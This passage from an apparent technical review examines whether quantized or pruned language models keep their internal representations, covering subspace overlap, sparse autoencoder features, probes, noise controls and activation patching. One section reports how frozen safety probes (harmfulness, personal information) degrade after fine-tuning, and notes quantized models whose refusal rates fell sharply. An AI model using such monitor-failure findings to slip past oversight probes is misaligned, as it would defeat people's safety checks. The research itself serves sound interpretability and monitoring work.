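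The argument is weaker for directions with little energy. An error 15 percent as long as the activation has 2.25 percent of its energy. Reversing the sign of the activity along one direction creates an error with four times that direction's energy. A 15 percent error could therefore reverse a direction that holds 0.5 percent of the activation's energy, because the reversal accounts for only 2 percent. An error spread evenly over thousands of dimensions wouldn't reverse it, but the 4-bit errors in Llama are not spread evenly.

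It is reasonable to expect a 4-bit copy's strongest directions to keep their meaning, because the copy inherited its weights from the full-precision network. That was known before anyone computed the overlap, so the expectation does not depend on the overlap. The expectation is less certain at 2 bits or after retraining, and it fails if the compression method rotates the coordinates.

### When similar representations guarantee similar function

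Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity under a strict definition of both. Let X be the input and let Z_1 and Z_2 be the two models' activations. The representations are similar if

I(X; Z_2 | Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 | Z_2) = 0,

where I(X; Z_2 | Z_1) is the information that Z_2 provides about the input beyond what Z_1 already provides. If both quantities are zero, the two representations contain the same information about the input. They must then contain the same information about anything that can be computed from the input, including the correct answer to any task with a definite answer.

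This version allows decoders of unlimited complexity. Almudévar and Ortega also prove a practical version for a limited family of maps, such as linear ones. Each representation must be able to reconstruct the other without loss using a map from that family, and applying two of the family's maps in a row must give another map in the family. They measure how close a pair comes to this condition with

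R² = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the target representation),

computed in both directions, and take the lower value. They tested the idea on 58 image models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. As R² approached 1, so did the probability that one model's activations, after a fitted conversion, gave the other model's remaining layers at least 95 percent of their usual accuracy.

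A high top-k overlap doesn't meet these conditions. It compares two sets of directions without matching the models' activations for each input, so it can't show that one model's activations predict the other's. It also leaves out everything outside the k directions. This truncation seems to matter in practice. SVCCA, which keeps only the leading directions, tracked the reconstruction score less closely than CKA did, and Almudévar and Ortega suggest that truncation explains the difference.

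Even perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the existing decoder works. In the Paris and Rome example, a simple linear map (swap the coordinates and rescale them) converts either model's activations exactly into the other's. The theorem then guarantees that some decoder can do equally well on both models, such as one that includes the conversion. But the original decoder gets every answer wrong. A compressed network's later layers are like the original decoder, because they receive activations that haven't been converted.

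### Low overlap with unchanged function

The overlap can also be low when the network computes exactly the same function. In the next example, all later layers read only coordinate 1:

| | Full-precision activation | Compressed activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 5) | 2 |
| Input 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −5) | 2 |
| Input 3 | (−2, 0) | (−2, 5) | −2 |
| Input 4 | (−2, 0) | (−2, −5) | −2 |

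The compressed layer has 100 units of energy on axis 2 and 16 on axis 1, so its first right singular direction is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The overlap at k = 1 is 0, but the output is the same for every input. A rotated model can also have a low overlap but compute the same function.

Real networks also reach similar results with different representations. Almudévar and Ortega often found that layers with low representational similarity had high functional similarity, because a task doesn't require two models to keep the same irrelevant details. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on the same difficult tasks could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks.

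Identical outputs on one test set don't prove that compression left the network's function unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues note that easy inputs can hide differences that appear on unfamiliar ones. A low overlap is therefore a reason to test the compressed model on a wider range of inputs, but it doesn't by itself show that compression has damaged the model.

### Regressing one model's coordinates on the other's

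An inexpensive way to detect a swap is to compare the two models' positions along each direction, input by input. This needs only the activation matrices that the analyst already has:

1. Project both models' activations onto the full-precision directions, giving X = A_fp V_fp and Y = A_q V_fp. Subtract the full-precision mean from both matrices before projecting.
2. For each direction, fit the line y = a + bx on half of the documents, where x is the full-precision coordinate and y is the compressed one.
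3. On the other half, measure the residual, the share of the variance in y that the line doesn't explain.
4. Fit all k coordinates together, predicting each column of Y from all the columns of X, to find out whether directions have mixed.

The slope b shows whether the signal kept its strength and sign, and the offset a shows whether its average moved. The residual shows how much of the compressed coordinate the original coordinate can't predict. In every row of the next table, the overlap for centered data is 1:

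| Change in the compressed model | Slope | Offset | Residual, separate fits | Residual, joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Signal 20% weaker | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Constant added to each coordinate | 1 | The constant | 0% | 0% |
| Paris and Rome swap axes | −1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent facts swap axes | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Noise as strong as the signal in each direction | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
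| Rows shuffled | About 0 | 0 | About 100% | About 100% |

Swapping Paris and Rome gives a slope of −1 because centering leaves a single direction with one answer at each end, and the swap reverses that direction. When two independent facts swap axes, each coordinate no longer predicts itself but perfectly predicts the other, so the joint fit leaves no residual.

For centered data, the slope along direction i is the factor c_i from the earlier control for error alignment. One minus the residual is the R² that Almudévar and Ortega use, applied here to one direction at a time. Reporting each direction separately shows failures in weak directions that an average weighted by variance would hide. Testing on separate documents matters too, because in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, linear regression without a held-out test also gave scores near 1 for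 data that lacked some of the task information.

The joint fit needs far more examples than directions. At k = 50, it estimates 50 slopes and one offset for each of the 50 predicted coordinates, or 2,550 coefficients in total. Half of the 2,116 Llama prompts would be enough to fit it, though each regression would have only about 20 examples per coefficient.

The analyst can run the same regression along any direction, including one outside the top k. For a linear probe, the natural choice is the probe's own direction. A slope near 1, an offset near 0 and a small residual mean that the probe receives nearly the same values from both models, whatever the overlap score. The regression does not show whether the compressed model's later layers still respond to those values in the same way. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

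## Testing whether the compressed model uses the directions in the same way

An analyst can run the full-precision model's sparse autoencoders and probes on the compressed model to test whether they still work. The analyst can test the later layers by adding noise to the activations, or swapping them between the models, and recording the effect on the output.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

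Singular directions needn't be easy to interpret, so researchers often use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder converts an activation x into a longer list of feature values z and rebuilds x from that list:

z = σ(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D z + b_D.

Here σ sets small or negative values to zero, and each column of W_D is the direction for one feature. A common form of training minimizes

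|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |z_j|,

which balances accurate reconstruction against the total strength of the active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active on each token.

Duan took published autoencoders for one layer each of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B (the Gemma one has 16,384 features) and, without retraining them, ran each on full-precision and quantized activations from the same tokens. For every feature active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, Duan computed the correlation between the two sets of values. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. In the paired regression, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a residual of 19 percent, and 0.5 to 75 percent.

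| Bits | Pythia: perplexity change | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: perplexity change | Gemma: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Most of the losses at 6 bits are partial. In Gemma, 48.7 percent of the features had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, and none had a correlation below 0.5. At 4 bits, 54.7 percent were below 0.5.

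Weak features were the least likely to survive compression. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their peak value at full precision and found that 5 percent of the lowest quarter survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92 percent of the highest quarter. Magnitude pruning with a similar effect on perplexity mostly damaged the same features. A top-k overlap score could easily fail to show this pattern, because strong features tend to contribute more to the leading singular directions.

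The survival rates depend on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80 percent of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44 percent with a cutoff of 0.95. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a feature that responds at half its original strength on every token has a correlation of 1.

The evidence that perplexity doesn't reflect this damage is weaker than it looks, because Duan's baseline was unusually high. Duan's full-precision Gemma had a perplexity of 458.5 on text split into short blocks and 46.4 with overlapping windows. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model. The gap suggests a problem with Duan's setup, possibly a missing start-of-text token, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu added to every window. The improvement at 7 bits may not occur in a model that is running normally. In Pythia, perplexity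 got worse at every step.

#### Transfer to pruned models

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili reached a more favourable conclusion in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They removed half the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with WANDA, which scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of the input it multiplies. They then compared three autoencoders on the pruned model: one trained on the unpruned model, a pruned copy of that autoencoder, and a new one trained on the pruned model's activations.

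The original autoencoder performed about as well as the retrained one. For the attention output in layer 12 of Gemma, the original scored 0.852 for preserving the pruned model's predictions, and the retrained one scored 0.824 (higher is better).

These results are compatible with Duan's because the two tests measure different things. Gupte and his co-authors mainly tested whether the old set of features can still describe the compressed activations, which is possible even if many individual features now respond to different tokens. Their reconstruction loss may also be too lenient a test, since in GPT-2 deleting up to 90 percent of the autoencoder's weights increased the loss only slightly for MLP and residual-stream outputs. An analyst who wants to reuse an interpretation of a particular feature needs the token-by-token correlation.

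### Probes

A linear probe is easier to test because its predictions can be checked against correct answers. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect four properties of a prompt: harmfulness, high stakes, personal information, and whether a request that sounds unsafe is actually unsafe. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at six depths. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the same models.

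The main measure was AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Share of cases losing 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit (NF4) rounding | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
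| LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

No probe's AUC fell below 0.7 in any of the 840 quantization cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in Qwen2.5 models, where refusal fine-tuning made frozen probes noticeably worse but quantization alone did not.

After fine-tuning, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance. The activations still contained the information, but the old probe direction no longer matched it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the angle between two models' safety directions did not reliably predict whether a probe still worked, and recommended measuring transfer directly.

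AUC can miss a drop in accuracy because it depends only on the order of the scores. In an example Varshney constructed, adding a constant to every score left AUC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the original threshold from 73.5 to 55.0 percent. An analyst should also report accuracy at the threshold the probe will use in practice.

A model's behaviour can also change while a probe's verdicts stay nearly the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) changed only the number of prompts that a 16-bit model processed at once, which slightly alters its rounding. This flipped 0.14 percent of probe verdicts but 2.1 percent of the model's top choices for the next token. A probe usually has a wide margin between its two classes, whereas the two most likely tokens are often nearly tied. Changes in behaviour can matter for safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports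 quantized models whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while their output quality held steady or improved.

Training a new probe on the compressed model tests whether its activations contain the information, but not whether a probe built on the original model still works. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) did this with 4-bit models and reached an AUC of 0.998 on a set of true and false answers, so the 4-bit activations do contain the information. Without a full-precision baseline, the result doesn't show whether compression weakened it.

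#### Reading the bit width from the activations

Probes can keep working even though compression leaves an obvious trace in the activations. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) ran identical prompts through 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of several models and trained a linear classifier to identify which version had produced a given activation. At the embedding layer, which they had not quantized, accuracy was 33.3 percent, the chance level. It rose to nearly 100 percent after the first quantized layer, stayed there through the middle layers and remained above 80 percent in the remaining layers.

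The trace is mainly in the direction of the activations. A classifier given only their lengths peaked at about 60 percent, while one given activations rescaled to the same length did as well as the original classifier.

A small, consistent shift is enough for a classifier to distinguish the compressed model's activations from the original's. Suppose a property of the input sets coordinate 1 to 3 or −3, while coordinate 2 varies by only about 0.01 between prompts. Compression adds 0.1 to coordinate 2 in every activation. A classifier can then identify the compressed model almost perfectly from coordinate 2, but a probe that reads coordinate 1 gets the same values as before. The centered overlap at k = 1 also stays at 1. High accuracy in this test therefore shows that the activations changed consistently, but is little evidence of whether the change matters.

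Very little of the trace that quantization leaves in the activations appeared in the generated text. Izawa and colleagues fed each version's responses into the 16-bit model and trained a classifier on the activations to identify which version had written them. It was right less than 40 percent of the time. This trace is also specific to the quantization method. When they trained the models to report their own bit width from their activations, the models succeeded with the quantization methods used in training but failed with new ones, and even with a different group size.

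### Noise of the same size

Compression error could do harm because of its size alone or because of its pattern. Sathyanarayanan and Xu separated these explanations by replacing real quantization error with artificial error of the same size. They quantized activations, unlike Zhou and colleagues, who quantized weights.

If only size mattered, the increase in the model's loss would be roughly

ΔL ≈ Σ F_j ε_j²,

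where ε_j is the error in coordinate j and F_j measures how sensitive the loss is to that coordinate. Any error with the same squared size in each coordinate would then do the same damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tried Gaussian noise with matching power, and also the real error with the sign of each entry chosen at random.

One of their tests was induction, in which the model has to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. When they quantized the residual stream after a single block to 3 bits, the models kept 0.1 percent of their accuracy on this test. The models kept 68 percent with Gaussian noise and 70 percent with randomized signs, so the pattern of signs caused most of the damage.

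Quantization rounds small values to zero. If the largest value in an activation is 70, the step at 4 bits is 10, and every value between -5 and 5 becomes zero. The error for each of these values is the negative of the value, so together the errors remove part of the signal. If the errors had random signs instead, about half of the small values would double rather than become zero, which would preserve more of the signal on average.

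Rotating the activations before rounding mostly removes this effect. 4-bit rounding deleted 19 to 31 percent of the energy in the input to the MLP's down-projection without rotation, and 0.5 percent with a full Hadamard rotation. With the rotation, matched Gaussian noise caused 81 to 121 percent as much damage to induction as the actual rounding error, depending on the model.

#### Perplexity and lost facts

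Even well-tuned 4-bit settings with rotation reduced accuracy by 10 to 23 percent on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer without a supporting text. Perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56.2 to 50.3 percent, while perplexity rose from 7.81 to 8.36.

The two percentages have different units, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure how much perplexity understates the loss. But perplexity ranked the settings well. Within each model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more accuracy in 33 of 34 pairs.

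Most of the lost facts were rare, judging by how many of the other three full-precision models could answer the same question. When none of them could, the best 4-bit version missed 43 to 51 percent of the questions its original had answered correctly. When all three could, it usually missed only 6 to 9 percent, though Qwen3-1.7B missed 19 percent. The original model's confidence in its answer didn't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues' prompts also test factual recall, so common and rare facts might give different results in a subspace comparison.

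Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tried to reduce the damage by protecting the directions to which the loss was most sensitive. This failed, as did four other attempts to repair or explain the damage, all judged by criteria they had set in advance. By contrast, FASC preserved more facts in low-rank compression by taking the loss into account. The results may differ because low-rank compression removes everything outside the chosen directions, which makes the choice very important, while quantization error affects every direction.

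#### Controls for a principal subspace

The choice of noise affects the conclusion. In Llama-3.2-3B, with rotation but less careful tuning, the real error made the model miss 227 of the 777 closed-book questions it had answered correctly. Randomizing the error's signs made it miss 242, but Gaussian noise made it miss 506, even though perplexity was nearly the same. The Gaussian noise matched the real error's power in each coordinate but did not reproduce how the error's size varied from token to token and across coordinates.

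To test whether alignment with the principal subspace makes an error harmful, an analyst can add two artificial errors to the full-precision model. One is the real error matrix E multiplied by a random rotation, which keeps the length of every token's error but removes any alignment. The other is E with its rows shuffled, which keeps the alignment but breaks the link between each error and its token. If the rotated error does much less damage than the shuffled one, alignment matters. If both do much less damage than the real error, the link to the token matters too.

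### Replacing part of the activation

Patching tests the principal subspace more directly. Let h_fp and h_q be the two models' activations at the same layer and token, and let P = V_fp V_fp^T be the projector onto the original's principal subspace. The analyst runs the compressed model and makes one of two replacements:

- inside patch: h_q + P(h_fp − h_q)
- outside patch: h_q + (I − P)(h_fp − h_q)

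For example, let h_fp = (3, 1) and h_q = (2, −1), with the first axis as the subspace. The inside patch gives (3, −1) and the outside patch gives (2, 1). Making both replacements gives h_fp, which is the full patch that Zhou and colleagues applied at one token. Patching every token is better, because attention in later layers would otherwise still use unpatched tokens.

The effect of each patch is easiest to read relative to the full patch:

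recovery = (y_patched − y_q) / (y_full − y_q),

where y is the correct answer's log-probability. This is only meaningful if the full patch makes a clear difference.

| Inside patch | Outside patch | Full patch | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Small effect | Large effect | The harmful error is inside the subspace, even if the overlap is high |
| Small effect | Large effect | Large effect | The harmful error is in directions that the overlap score leaves out |
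| Moderate effect | Moderate effect | Large effect | Both parts of the error do harm |
| Small effect | Small effect | Large effect | Later layers need both parts to be correct |
| Small effect | Small effect | Small effect | Restoring the activations at this layer isn't enough, so the later layers are probably damaged |

When k = 50, the outside patch covers 4,046 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the analyst should repeat the inside patch with random 50-dimensional subspaces and report how much of the error's energy each patch removes. If the inside patch has a large effect but removes little energy, that would be good evidence that the principal subspace is important.

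The two effects needn't add up, because later layers are nonlinear. Sathyanarayanan and Xu split quantization error into parts that added up exactly, but in one layer input of Qwen3-4B, one part alone damaged retrieval more than the whole error did. A partial patch can also make a correct output wrong. Suppose the output is the sum of two coordinates, and the activation is (3, 0) in the original model and (1, 2) in the compressed model. Both give 3, but replacing only the compressed model's first coordinate with the original's gives (3, 2) and an output of 5.

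The same problem makes it risky to patch block outputs. Chen and colleagues found that each layer's new error partly cancels the error carried over from earlier layers. Replacing a block's output with the original model's removes this cancellation but leaves the earlier error in place. Patching the residual stream avoids the problem.

Patching each model's full activations into the other can separate damage to the activations from damage to the later layers. Any difference from the original's output comes from the later layers when the compressed model's later layers run on the original's activations, and from the activations when the original's later layers run on the compressed model's activations.

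#### When patching a subspace misleads

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that patching a subspace can produce the expected output through a path the model doesn't normally use. For example, a small network could convert a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h_2 + h_3, where h_2 and h_3 are the second and third coordinates, so that the output is always x. Coordinate 1 equals x but has no effect on the output, and coordinate 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

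Suppose x is 1, and we patch in the activation for x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used coordinate 1 to activate coordinate 2 and left coordinate 3, which normally determines the output, unchanged. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores x. Makelov and his co-authors reported the same effect in language models, on factual recall and on identifying the right name in a sentence. They also described a case where subspace patching worked as intended.

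Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The risk is greatest when an analyst searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output. SVD doesn't do this, and it can't select a direction along which the activations never vary. Let w be such a direction, so that Aw = 0 for the centered activation matrix. Since v_i = A^T u_i / s_i,

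w · v_i = (Aw) · u_i / s_i = 0

for every direction with a nonzero singular value. In the example, the first right singular direction is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching along it gives (5, 0, 5), the network's normal activation for x = 5. A partial patch between two models can still create a combination that neither model would produce, however, so the random-subspace control remains necessary.

An analyst can also steer both models by adding the same multiple of a direction to their activations, then compare how much the outputs change. Similar changes over a range of multiples would be good evidence that the later layers still use the direction in the same way. The comparison requires a reliable measure of the outputs. Varshney collected 45,000 completions to test interventions on quantized models but withheld the success rates because he had not checked his automatic refusal classifier against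 human judgment.

### Agreement on individual questions

The last comparison is between the two models' decisions. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, define correctness agreement as the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both have an accuracy of 60 percent, this share can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. Here is one possibility:

| | Compressed model correct | Compressed model wrong |
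|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 50% | 10% |
| Original wrong | 10% | 30% |

The correctness agreement is 50 percent. Dividing this by the original model's accuracy gives the share of the original's correct answers that the compressed model kept, 83 percent, which is easier to compare between models.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, here 80 percent. P_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, here 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. This gives κ = 0.58. A κ of 1 would mean that the models are right on exactly the same questions.

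Rababah and colleagues quantized four language models to between 2 and 8 bits and tested them on multiple-choice benchmarks. They report that the set of questions a model answered correctly usually changed even when accuracy and perplexity held steady. Their measure doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another, so the chosen answers are worth recording too.

Some disagreement would occur even without compression, since 2.1 percent of next-token choices changed with batch size. Running the full-precision model twice with different batch sizes gives a baseline for this disagreement. The analyst can then check whether the questions with changed answers had unusually large errors inside or outside the principal subspace. This would only show a correlation, but it would suggest which patch to try.

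Each test answers a different question:

| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a feature respond to the same tokens? | Correlate its values using a frozen sparse autoencoder | Whether the output depends on that feature |
| Does an existing probe still work? | Apply the frozen probe at its original threshold | Whether later layers use the same direction |
| Is the information still present? | Train a new probe on each model | Whether existing tools can read it |
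| Has compression left a consistent trace? | Train a classifier to identify the bit width | Whether the trace affects anything |
| Is the error harmful because of its size or its pattern? | Substitute artificial error of the same size | Which directions matter, unless the noise controls for them |
| Is the harmful error inside the principal subspace? | Patch the inside and outside parts separately | What information the error changed |
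| Do later layers respond in the same way? | Run them on the original's activations, or steer both models | Whether they also respond the same way to other inputs |
| Do the models get the same questions right? | Measure correctness agreement | Why an answer changed |
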